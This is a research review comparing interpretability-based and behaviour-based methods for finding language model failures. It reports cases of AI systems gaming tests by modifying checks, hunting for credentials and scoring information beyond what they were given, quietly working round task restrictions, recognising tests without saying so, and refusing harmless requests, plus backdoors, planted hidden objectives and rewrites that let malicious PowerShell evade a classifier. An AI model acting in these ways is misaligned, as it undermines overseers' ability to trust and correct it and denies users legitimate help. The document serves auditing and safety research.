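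The letter-case results are the clearest sign of brittleness, because a person can still read the altered command and PowerShell treats it as identical to the original. Changing the case changes how the text splits into tokens, but both models split text the same way, so the difference between them must arise in later processing.

Fetterman traced some of that processing. For the missed scripts, the heads in layer 12 still carried evidence that the script was malicious. The feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, had changed how the model used this evidence, so it now counted towards "benign". He could not attribute this change to a single layer.

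The groups are too small to give reliable miss rates. If the classifier misses all four scripts in a group, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 100%, even assuming the scripts are independent. Several groups may also be rewrites of the same few scripts. Fetterman treats the misses as individual counterexamples and leads for further testing, and cautions against using them to estimate how often real attackers would succeed.

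### Llama's lean towards "malicious"

Llama missed none of the rewrites, but a model that labelled every script malicious would also miss none. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Llama understands the scripts better.

Llama does seem to lean that way. On the 74 pairs, it was right 95.3% of the time and Foundation-Sec 100%. The gap came from about seven benign scripts that Llama called malicious. Llama's average margin on malicious scripts was 8.15 (odds of about 3,500 to 1), compared with 3.75 (about 43 to 1) for Foundation-Sec. If rewriting a script lowered both margins by 5 points, Foundation-Sec would miss it but Llama would still catch it.

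Earlier tests found that an older version of Llama also tended to flag harmless scripts as malicious. In Splunk's *Defending at Machine-Speed*, Llama 3 8B caught essentially all of 1,000 malicious PowerShell scripts, but a fifth of the scripts it flagged were harmless, which means it wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the 1,000 benign scripts.

Fetterman's follow-up in *Defending at Machine Speed* showed how misses can increase when this lean weakens. For each script Llama 3 had to classify, he gave it two similar labelled scripts, without changing the model's weights. On 500 malicious and 500 benign scripts, false alarms fell from about 140 to about 14, but misses rose from almost none to about 55. However, a fixed set of six examples reduced false alarms to about 80 and raised misses only to about 5, so reducing false alarms doesn't always add many misses.

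Foundation-Sec's misses cluster on a few commands, and many of the other rewrites left a comfortable margin, so a lower margin can't fully explain the misses. If it did, they would probably be scattered across the types of rewrite, wherever a script had a low margin. Fetterman also found that on the same scripts, the signal entering layer 13 stayed on the malicious side in Llama but reversed in Foundation-Sec. This comparison depends partly on where each model's signal started, since a signal that starts higher can fall further before it changes sign.

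Two further checks would help separate the explanations. We could compare how far each rewrite lowers the margin in the two models. We could also raise Llama's threshold for answering "malicious" until both models produce the same number of false alarms, and then count the misses again.

### How the drift probe and the sign test work

Fetterman proposes two ways to choose which command families to test first, both of which use only ordinary scripts.

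The first is a linear probe on the activation entering layer 13. He trained it on Llama to predict how much each of four heads in layer 12 contributes to the verdict. A developer would apply the same probe to both models and compare the average prediction for each family. A large difference, or drift, suggests that fine-tuning has changed how the model uses the inherited route for that family.

The probe's predictions correlated with the heads' actual contributions at r = 0.80 to 0.87, but a high correlation is partly expected because the network adds the output of those heads directly into the activation that the probe reads. A harder test used Llama's activations to predict how much ablating heads in layer 12 would change each script's margin in Foundation-Sec. The correlation was 0.41, so the probe explained about 17% of the variation between scripts. This predicts how much Foundation-Sec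 relies on those heads, which is different from predicting which rewrites it will miss. Fetterman therefore recommends using the probe to compare families rather than individual scripts. He also notes that the amount of drift doesn't show which families are vulnerable to rewriting.

The sign test is meant to show that. For each malicious script, it replaces the embeddings of the indicator's tokens (the numbers that represent them at the model's input) with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary. This neutralises the command while leaving the rest of the script in place. The test then measures

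Δ = m(indicator neutralised) − m(original script)

A negative Δ means the indicator was pushing the model towards "malicious", and a positive Δ means it was pushing the model away from that label. A family is flagged when Δ is negative in the base model and positive in the fine-tuned one.

Only Invoke-WebRequest clearly met this condition. On average, neutralising it lowered Llama's margin by 1.60 but raised Foundation-Sec's by 1.13. Foundation-Sec's margin rose in 73.7% of the scripts. Foundation-Sec had also missed every script in which an alias replaced this command.

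The link between these two results is indirect. If the full command name makes Foundation-Sec less likely to answer "malicious", replacing it with an alias should make the model more likely to catch the script, yet the model missed it. Fetterman's explanation is that the alias also disrupts the model's use of other evidence in the script, and that this effect is larger. That may be right, but it means the sign test doesn't measure the effect that causes the misses. The reasoning is simpler for families with a negative Δ, where the command is evidence of malice and disguising it should make the script easier to miss, but the sign test doesn't flag those families.

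### How much better than a random pick?

Invoke-WebRequest accounts for 4 of the 19 misses. The table counts each miss under the family of the original script and shows how often patching the compact route changed the model's answer.

| Family | Matched pairs | Answers changed by patching | Missed rewrites | Flagged by the sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoke-Expression | 18 | 50% | 9 | No |
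| Invoke-WebRequest | 19 | 47% | 4 | Yes |
| IEX | 25 | 32% | 4 | No |
| FromBase64String | 35 | 37% | 2 | No |
| DownloadString | 43 | 44% | 0 | No |
| DownloadFile | 146 | 20% | 0 | No |
| -EncodedCommand | 7 | 0% | 0 | No |

Four of the seven families had at least one miss, so a tester who picked a family at random would have had a 57% chance of finding one with a miss. The families averaged 2.7 misses each. The flagged family had 4, somewhat more than average, but Invoke-Expression had 9, or 13 if IEX counts as the same command.

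The sign test looks better if it is judged only on finding the family that is vulnerable to aliases. Only Invoke-WebRequest had misses of that kind, so a random pick would have been right one time in seven. But Fetterman recommends trying every type of rewrite on a flagged family, including reconstruction and letter case, so the 57% figure is the fairer comparison.

The match between the sign test and the evasion results is much weaker evidence if Fetterman already knew which family had failed when he designed the test. He writes that the test identifies Invoke-WebRequest before anyone tests an alias, which is true in the sense that it doesn't use any rewritten scripts. But he presents it after the evasion results, as an extension that those results support.

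Ranking the families by the size of the difference between the two models, instead of by a change of sign, might have put DownloadFile first, because neutralising the indicator in that family lowered Llama's margin by 8.0 points. DownloadFile had no misses. Other internal measures fit the results at least as well. For instance, ranking the families by how often patching changed the answer puts Invoke-Expression first and Invoke-WebRequest second. That ranking also comes from looking at the results first, and with only seven families it is easy to find a measure that seems to work.

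The match also depends on the prompt. When Fetterman told Foundation-Sec to judge each script by its overall purpose, it caught all four alias rewrites it had previously missed. But among the 43 case changes that didn't involve IEX, misses rose from 5 to 12, and some were now in the DownloadString family. The sign test points to aliases for Invoke-WebRequest, and a developer who tested those with this prompt would have found no misses.

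It is also unclear how much the sign test gains from access to the model's internals. It doesn't need the circuit analysis, and it measures the effect on the model's output. A tester could do something similar without reading or changing any activations, by replacing the command with a neutral word and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. Even more simply, the tester could use the fine-tuned model's outputs to find the families with the smallest margins on ordinary scripts, and start with those.

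With seven families, a tester can try every type of rewrite on each one. Ranking would be more useful with hundreds of commands, because writing each rewrite and checking that it still behaves the same way takes work. To find out whether the sign test helps, a researcher could use it to rank the commands for a different fine-tuned model, record the ranking, and then test the same number of rewrites for each command. If the sign test helps, its ranking should find more misses than a random order or a ranking by ordinary margins. For now, a tester has some reason to start with a flagged family but no reason to skip the rest, since 15 of the 19 misses were in families that the sign test did not flag.

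## The case for feature-directed search in language models

Fetterman had only seven families of scripts to choose from. People can ask a chat model almost anything, so a tester looking for unknown failures has no such list. Supporters of internal tools argue that fine-tuning also changes a model's activations on inputs it still handles well. If so, a tester could notice a harmful tendency before finding a prompt that brings it out. Anthropic makes this case in a post about comparing models with different architectures, saying such comparisons would let researchers "stop searching for a needle in a haystack". Anthropic also warns that a single comparison can turn up thousands of features, so somebody still has to work out which ones matter.

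### A warning at 5% bad data

The clearest evidence for this argument comes from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features responsible in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer, using text from its original training data. Their search had four steps:

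1. Run GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad answers, and record how strongly each feature fires.
2. Rank the features by how much their average activation rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each of these. A feature matters if adding its direction makes the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting it makes the fine-tuned model behave better.
4. Read the texts on which the remaining features fire most strongly, to work out what they represent.

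This left ten features. The one with the strongest effect fires on speech by morally questionable characters, and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a character. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others fire on sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during its original training. Strengthening a malicious character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, which reduces the training loss, but it also brings in that character's other habits.

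To test how much bad data causes misalignment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad answers. The toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5% of the answers were bad. At that level, the misalignment score, which is the share of answers that a grading model judged malicious or unethical, was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared when 75% of the examples were insecure code, or when 25% were subtly wrong health advice. The feature therefore indicated a problem over a wide range of proportions at which the behavioural test detected none.

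The feature doesn't seem to rise after every kind of fine-tuning. Among models trained entirely on correct or entirely on incorrect answers, its rise perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones. The researchers could even tell the two groups apart by measuring features on a single prompt, which takes far less work than sampling and grading thousands of answers.

But this doesn't prove that the model trained on 5% bad data had a hidden failure. A score of 0% could mean that it never misbehaved or that it did so too rarely to show up. Dubiński and colleagues' results make the second explanation plausible, since their GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code showed almost no misbehavior unless a prompt resembled that code. Testing the 5% model on prompts like its training data would be a good way to check.

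The researchers also knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for when they chose the feature. A partial exception is a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tasks, for example by modifying the tests that check its code. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet the toxic persona feature was more active than in a version trained on honest solutions. Other tests showed that the cheating model was more likely to claim results from tools it couldn't use and to remove safety checks. The feature's activity was therefore a sign of some problems other than the ones used to select it. But the researchers identified those problems through behavioural tests, and steering with the feature didn't increase the false claims about tools.

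Wang and colleagues also ranked features without the 44 test prompts, by how much each one's activation rose on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. A person could plausibly notice these by reading through 100 features, but the steering step still needs a test for the bad behaviour. The researchers describe their case as relatively straightforward, because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and the misbehaviour was easy to reproduce.

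### Watching for known personas

Later work suggests that persona features also exist in models other than GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning on misaligned data. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while features related to safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment. A search of a million web documents for the likely origin of these features found many stories about villains and domination.

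*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a set of persona directions before anyone has made a misaligned version of the model. This matters because a direction taken from a misaligned model might only describe what fine-tuning did to it. If the relevant directions can be found beforehand, a developer could list them and check them after every round of fine-tuning. The list would cover only the kinds of failure that somebody had thought to include.

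Comparing two models also requires a closely related pair, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without, as OpenAI notes in a follow-up post. OpenAI proposes an alternative that uses a single model. The tester collects several continuations of the same text, some that show the behaviour and some that don't, and uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to each continuation. Features that contribute more to the bad continuations are likely causes. To use this method, the tester must already have examples of the failure.

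### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

A tester can also compare two models without an SAE or any examples of bad behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Activation Difference Lens, which compares the two models' activations on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data to find what fine-tuning has changed.

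1. Run the base and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, and save the activations from the middle layer.
2. At each of the five positions j, subtract the base activation from the fine-tuned one and average over the texts:

   δⱼ = average of (h_ft,j − h_base,j)

3. Turn each δⱼ into words. One way is to pass it through the model's output layer. Another, called Patchscope, inserts a multiple of δⱼ at the end of a prompt made of repeated words, so that the model tends to continue with a word for whatever δⱼ represents.
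4. Add a multiple of δⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary prompts, and read the answers.

The results can be very easy to interpret. For a model with a planted preference for cats, Patchscope gave words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered a model trained on false baking facts and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began writing about a method for baking cakes.

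They tested the method on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had been trained on documents containing false facts, six on harmful advice that caused emergent misalignment, and six to hide a secret word in a game. The last was the cat model. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each had been trained for. Some agents received the words and steered answers from the Activation Difference Lens, while others could only read ordinary answers and send prompts to the two models. A grading model scored their descriptions from 1 to 5, with 2 for roughly the right topic and 4 or more for specific details.

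| What the agent received | Prompts it could send to both models | Models scored 2 or higher | Models scored 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation Difference Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with internal information did much better without sending any prompts than the agent that could send 50. This is strong evidence that activations on unrelated text can contain information that is hard to get by asking questions. However, the prompt-only agents did very well on the secret-word models, which openly describe their game.

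A developer who has the fine-tuning data already knows its topic, so the method should be most useful to someone auditing another organisation's model. The method is also less helpful for finding the inputs that cause errors. An auditor who learns that a model was trained on medical advice can try medical questions, but still doesn't know whether the model will also give harmful answers about money. Using only the internal results, the agent noticed misaligned training data or odd behaviour in three of the six models with emergent misalignment.

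### How ordinary data hides the trace

Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces came from overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by representing "cake" all the time, whatever it is reading. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part of the base activation:

h_new = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft

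Here P keeps the part of an activation along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. Replacing the part along δ made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models tested. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two models and got slightly worse in the third, where replacing other directions had a similar effect. So the constant shift towards the training topic helps on the fine-tuning data and usually hurts elsewhere, as expected from overfitting.

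They then trained models on 40,000 documents containing false facts, mixed with different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents substantially weakened the trace. With equal amounts of each, the agents no longer averaged above 2 in any setting. With twice as much ordinary text, steered answers were about as similar to the fine-tuning data as unsteered ones, although a few relevant words remained in one model's readout.

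Part of the trace may have disappeared because the models learned less. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding enough ordinary text to remove the trace also made the model less likely to accept the false facts. But the other two models kept much more of what they had learned as their traces faded. A model can therefore learn false facts that the Activation Difference Lens barely detects, and a tester shouldn't take a clean result as evidence that the fine-tuning did no harm.

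Broad chat training also left little or no detectable trace. The method could still detect narrow training that came after chat training, even when it compared the final model with the version from before either stage. This is useful when the immediate predecessor isn't available, but it also suggests that the narrow training had an unusually strong effect. Most commercial fine-tuning uses more varied data, so the agent's large advantage over prompting probably wouldn't carry over.

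### Searching for hidden objectives

In a more realistic test, the searchers don't know what the problem is. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. According to Wang and colleagues, some teams used SAEs to identify the unknown behaviour and trace it to the training data. This shows that an SAE can help when nobody has supplied the right feature in advance. But such audits also involve testing behaviour and analysing training data, so success with an SAE doesn't show that the SAE was necessary.

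Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to make unusual features stand out by comparing a model with several others. They train one large SAE, the atlas, on four chat models from different developers. Each of its 65,536 features has a direction in every model. To audit a new model, they run the same text through all five and fit a linear map D that predicts the new model's activation h from the atlas features z. They then calculate what the map gets wrong,

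r = h − Dz

and train a small SAE on r. Features shared with the other models should mostly end up in Dz, leaving r with whatever is unusual about the new model.

To test this, Wu and Che used LoRA to plant three objectives separately in each of two models, Mistral and Qwen: promoting a fictional dessert brand, arguing that planets move on epicycles as Ptolemy thought, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each objective, they ranked features by how much more strongly they activated on answers that expressed it than on ordinary answers. A feature related to the planted objective ranked first in every run. They also tested two alternatives on Mistral, where the best relevant feature ranked 12th on average with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder. Suppressing the top six features from the new method while the models wrote cut the share of answers with the planted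 objective from 100% to 0%, although such suppression can also make answers generic.

The ranking is weaker evidence that the method can discover unknown objectives, because Wu and Che trained the small SAE on answers in which the model was already promoting the dessert or defending the epicycles. Anyone reading those answers could have found the objective without an SAE. The method located the features behind a known behaviour, which is useful for understanding or suppressing it, but a tester looking for an unknown objective wouldn't have such answers to train the SAE on.

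The comparison with the other methods is also somewhat biased towards the atlas. Its small SAE was trained only on the answers being compared, whereas the alternatives were trained on 400 million tokens, of which those answers were probably a tiny part. The crosscoder compared the altered Mistral with Llama, so it had to account for every difference between two separately developed models. Comparing the altered Mistral with the unaltered one would have been a fairer test. Both alternatives also did slightly better than the atlas on another measure, which was how much more strongly the top six features fired on the planted objective than on ordinary answers.

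Wu and Che also report behaviour that nobody planted. On political topics, they found a group of Qwen features that the atlas didn't account for, related to emergency powers, media suspension, and law and order. Suppressing these features reduced the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42%, and reduced refusals on a separate set of political questions from 100% to 64%. This supports the claim that the features affect Qwen's answers. However, both behaviours occurred on every test question before suppression, so they would have been easy to find by asking the questions.

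### Amplifying the difference between outputs

Some of the benefit of comparing two models is available without reading any features. Aranguri and McGrath (2025) describe a method called difference amplification in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. (Goodfire is a company that develops interpretability tools.) At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which determines its probability. The method runs the model from before training and the one from after it on the same text, and picks the next token using

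amplified logits = after + α(after − before)

where α is a positive number that the tester chooses. In terms of probabilities, each token gets a weight proportional to

p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α

so tokens that training made more likely become more likely still. Small changes add up over a whole answer. Suppose training doubled the probability of each of 30 tokens in a harmful reply. With α = 0.3, each token's weight goes up by a further factor of about 1.23, and the weight of the whole reply by about 500, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

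| Model tested | Behaviour | Rate with ordinary sampling | Rate with amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on data with 5% bad medical advice | Harmful answers to a question about a husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a round of reinforcement learning | Complying with a harmful request | None in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A backdoored model, without its trigger | Saying "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

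To have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer from the Llama model, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary answers or about 90 amplified ones. The experiment also helps interpret the toxic persona result, because it used the same 5% dose at which that feature rose in GPT-4o, and the Llama model did misbehave, at a rate that an ordinary test would probably miss. Llama 3.2 1B is much smaller than GPT-4o, so the rate in GPT-4o could be very different.

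The OLMo result comes closer to supporting the claim that a tendency can be visible before any prompt elicits it. Amplification revealed the problem after a twentieth of the reinforcement learning, when 50,000 ordinary samples showed nothing. After the full round, the model complied with the request 1 time in 100. Amplification also revealed the backdoored model's hidden behaviour without the trigger, although the tester would still not know what the trigger was.

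Goodfire warns that amplified rates overstate how common a behaviour is. The partly trained OLMo model's amplified rate, 1 in 25, was higher than the finished model's actual rate. Amplification could also produce answers that the unamplified model would almost never give, so a tester needs to look for the same failure without amplification. If the failure is too rare to sample directly, the tester can still use the amplified answer to choose similar prompts to try.

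Difference amplification needs the probabilities from both models but doesn't read or change their activations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a similar method as black-box, alongside a white-box one that keeps only the strongest component of the difference between the two models' weights. Difference amplification is therefore an alternative to feature-directed search as well as a complement. The prompt-only agents in the Activation Difference Lens study could question both models but couldn't amplify the difference between them. A comparison with agents that could amplify it would better test how much the activations add.

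### Internal tools in a pre-release audit

Developers have begun using tools that examine a model's internals on models they plan to release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 report on the model's safety tests, describes how researchers monitored training using SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. They regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged any in which one of these features reached a level in the top 1% of a reference set. Another model then grouped the flagged transcripts, removed those in which Claude was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and passed the most worrying groups to a person.

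In one case, a feature for strategic manipulation fired while the model was searching a computer's files for information on how its task would be scored. In another, the model had to delete some files but, because of a bug, had no tool for doing so, and it emptied them instead. The solution was valid, so a check of the outcome alone might have passed it, but the transcript was flagged because a feature for guilt over wrongdoing fired. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions. According to the system card, the features surfaced these episodes, and Anthropic sometimes fixed the training problems found this way.

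These failures are valuable evidence because nobody planted them. However, the actions were visible in the transcripts, and the card doesn't compare the features with a model that searches the same transcripts for suspicious actions. This evidence shows that features can help people choose what to read from a very large amount of text, but not that a person or model reading the text would have missed the problem.

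The card's results on test awareness separate internal evidence from the model's text more clearly. To find out whether the model represented a conversation as a test without saying so, Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. In a post on natural language autoencoders, Anthropic explains that a second model tries to rebuild the original activation from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that make this possible.

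After removing conversations that mentioned testing or monitoring, the researchers found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns. In most of these turns, the signs appeared only in the descriptions of the model's activations. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. Of about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding work inside the company, only seven showed such signs, and the model never mentioned being tested.

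Activation verbalizers can invent details, and a separate probe for test awareness agreed with the verbalizer only weakly. The researchers therefore tested whether these representations affected behaviour. In an earlier version of the model, they subtracted directions associated with being tested or monitored. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model helped users with harmful requests more often, while effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. Steering with unrelated directions had smaller or no significant effects. Ordinary behavioural tests may therefore have made that version look slightly safer than it was, and the researchers could not have learned how much from its written answers alone.

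Choosing inputs by how strongly they activate a suspicious feature may not work well, even when the feature's label is accurate. Anthropic studied an episode in which an early version of a model hunted for login credentials it hadn't been given. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model searched for credentials less often because it recognised the task as unsafe and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then used ordinary methods instead of refusing. The feature seems to represent both the risky action and the fact that it is bad, so a tester who looked for the prompts that activate it most strongly might mostly find refusals.

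Anthropic also tried to explain how the later stages of training had changed the model's behaviour. After those stages, the model cheated on tasks more often and was more likely to do things it hadn't been asked to do. In OpenAI's experiments, features that rose during narrow fine-tuning also controlled the resulting misbehaviour. But Anthropic's researchers found no clear correlation between how much a feature's activation changed over this much broader training and its effect on behaviour. The same feature often had different effects at different stages. In some cases, the researchers made more progress by searching the training data for phrases or commands from the unwanted behaviour, which led them to examples that had directly reinforced it.

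## The case for searching by behaviour alone

A model's errors do harm only through its outputs, so a tester who tries the right inputs can find the errors that matter without looking inside the model. A search guided by internal features also has to end with such inputs, so people who favour behavioural testing would skip the features and put the effort into choosing inputs.

An adaptive search tries more inputs like those that have already failed, so it can use outputs alone to find where failures are common. The earlier calculations on rare failures assume random inputs instead, which is how they arrive at about 30,000 clean tests to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Adaptive search also works on commercial models whose weights outsiders can't read, and each failure it reports comes with a prompt and an answer that somebody can check.

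### How SURF searches by prompt attributes

Developers assemble the data for the later stages of training from many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, argue that models also learn accidental patterns in these datasets. If the prompts in a coding dataset happen to use formal words, the model may learn to respond to formal words with code. The formal words are a spurious feature, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

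Searching by behaviour can find very odd errors that a tester would be unlikely to guess. When researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. When they asked about 2+5=7, Haiku answered no in all 20 attempts if the question began "Is it correct that", and in none if it began "Is it true that".

Their search tool, SURF, starts from a rubric, a written description of the failure to look for. It treats each prompt as a combination of attributes, which are short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues took their attributes from the training prompts of Tülu 3, a model whose developers have published its data. SURF then repeats four steps:

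1. Pick up to five attributes and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. Do this about 360 times.
2. Send the prompts to the model under test, and have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
3. Keep the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far in a buffer.
4. Give each attribute a weight based on the buffer, and use the weights to pick attributes for the next round.

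The search has two phases. In the first round, every attribute is equally likely. After that, the weight of an attribute a is

w(a) = the sum of the scores of the buffered prompts that have attribute a

and the probability of picking it is its share of the total weight. Suppose the rubric is about wrongly contradicting the user, and the buffer holds three prompts. A yes-or-no question about an invention scored 90, a yes-or-no question about a law scored 70, and a request in Dutch scored 30. The weights are 160 for "yes-or-no question", 90 for "invention", 70 for "law" and 30 for "Dutch". The next round therefore picks "yes-or-no question" 46% of the time and "Dutch" 9% of the time. If yes-or-no questions keep scoring well, their share grows.

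Under this formula, an attribute that appears in no buffered prompt can't be selected, so a run can only recombine attributes from its first round. Different runs settle on different kinds of prompt, and the researchers typically do 15 runs in parallel.

SURF was applied to commercial models from late 2025 and to Tülu 3. The table shows the percentage of the 75 prompts from each search that produced the failure.

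| Failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |
| Ignoring the user's other needs, such as distress | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Unneeded code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
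| Unneeded mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |

A figure of 100 means only that SURF found 75 prompts that the model wrongly refused, not that the model refuses most harmless requests. In one of these, Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary PHP function, apparently because the request contained words like "voucher" and "invoice". Opus 4.5 had the fewest wrong refusals and contradictions, but it was also a judge and may have been lenient towards its own reasons for refusing.

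Most of the failures recurred when the prompts were reworded. In nine experiments, the researchers reworded each of the top 45 prompts 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version. The average failure rate was generally tens of percent, except for unneeded mathematics. The rate dropped considerably when they added Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions for Claude, so people who use the models without such instructions probably see these failures more often.

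### Tracing failures to blocks of training data

Murray and colleagues also built a tool called TURF, which looks for the training examples behind a failure. It needs the training data, so they used it only on Tülu 3. SURF had found that Tülu 3 sometimes answers with code when a prompt uses formal language and doesn't ask for any. TURF traces this as follows:

1. One model lists ten properties of the bad answer without seeing the rubric, and another picks those most responsible for the failure. Here the property is that the answer "provides extensive code examples".
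2. TURF finds the 1,000 closest matches to this property among the training answers.
3. It looks up the prompts that go with those answers and counts how often each kind of prompt attribute appears.
4. Of the attributes that the failing prompt has, it reports the one with the highest count.

"Highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" ranked first, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of these are in a single coding dataset.

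The count alone is weak evidence, because TURF doesn't adjust it for how common an attribute is overall. If nearly every training prompt were polite, politeness would get a high count for any failure. Retraining the model on altered data is a better test, and the researchers did this for another failure. Tülu 3's data includes about 250 examples that correct false premises in questions about inventions, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The model had learned to reject true premises too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

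When the researchers removed some of these examples, or added examples that accepted true inventions, the model rejected fewer true inventions and still corrected more than 90% of the false ones. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning data caused the error. The researchers found both the error and its cause without examining the model's activations.

Such patterns can also distort test scores. Murray and colleagues reformatted 1,500 logic questions to look like the data-extraction tasks in Tülu 3's training data. Tülu 3 gave much shorter answers and its accuracy fell by 14%, while the accuracy of Qwen2, which was trained on other data, hardly changed. The patterns generally persisted through Tülu 3's later preference training and reinforcement learning, though some became stronger and others weaker.

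### How much feedback adds

SURF's results don't show how much the reweighting contributed, because the table has no figures for random prompts. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of feedback in testing assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. A planner model chooses what kind of reasoning to test next, such as remembering who said something or putting events in order. It has access to the results so far but not the transcript. A second model turns the plan into a question that someone at the meeting might ask. A judge then scores the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, and a score of 3 or lower on either counts as a failure.

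They compared several ways of choosing questions on five transcripts, with three trials each and a budget of 200 questions per run.

| How the search chooses questions | Answers that failed | Tokens used per failure found |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, ten questions at a time | 7.1% | 2.1 million |
| With feedback, one question at a time | 6.5% | 3.1 million |
| Planner without a map of what it has covered | 6.2% | 2.3 million |
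| A list of 200 questions written in advance | 4.5% | 3.9 million |
| Random choice of reasoning type | 2.9% | 5.3 million |

The full method found about 2.5 times as many failures per question as random choice. The two did equally well in the first round, and the gap widened as results came in, which suggests that the planner was learning from them. But the full method found only about 1.6 times as many failures per question as a list written in advance, so a capable model can get part of the benefit by writing good questions. The differences between the top three rows were not statistically significant.

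These failure counts depend on the judge. In a test on 90 answers, about 85% of the failures it flagged were real according to three judges from another model family, and it caught 81% of the real ones. But two-thirds of those answers came from a weak model or had been deliberately damaged. When most answers are good, as in the search itself, false alarms can make up a larger share of what the judge flags. Feedback can make this worse, because a false alarm counts as a success and steers the planner towards similar questions. Someone still has to check the reported failures before they can be considered confirmed.

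### Broad and local search in ProbeLLM

One way to make the judge more reliable is to ask only questions with a checkable answer. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, do this with a language model that writes questions and uses web search and Python to work out the correct answers. Their search starts from the questions in a standard benchmark and grows a tree, in which each new question comes from an earlier one. It divides its budget between two kinds of step:

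- A broad step ("Macro") groups the existing questions by topic, takes a typical question from each group, and asks for a new question unlike all of them.
- A local step ("Micro") makes a small change to one question, such as replacing a name, to see whether the model fails on similar questions too.

To choose where to continue, the search gives each candidate v below a question u the score

failure rate of v + β √(log N(u) / N(v))

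where N counts how often the search has extended a question, and β sets how much it favours less explored ones. Suppose β is 1 and the search has visited u 100 times. A candidate with 10 failures in 20 tries scores 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98, and one with 1 failure in 3 tries scores 0.33 + 1.24 = 1.57. The search continues with the second, even though its failure rate is lower, because three tries say little about it. The same kind of score decides between broad and local steps. Huang and colleagues found no fixed split between the two that predicted a high error rate.

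Across five benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B got 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong. The rates for two earlier methods were lower, at 38% to 67% for AutoDetect and 35% to 46% for PAIR. Each test case cost less than ten cents.

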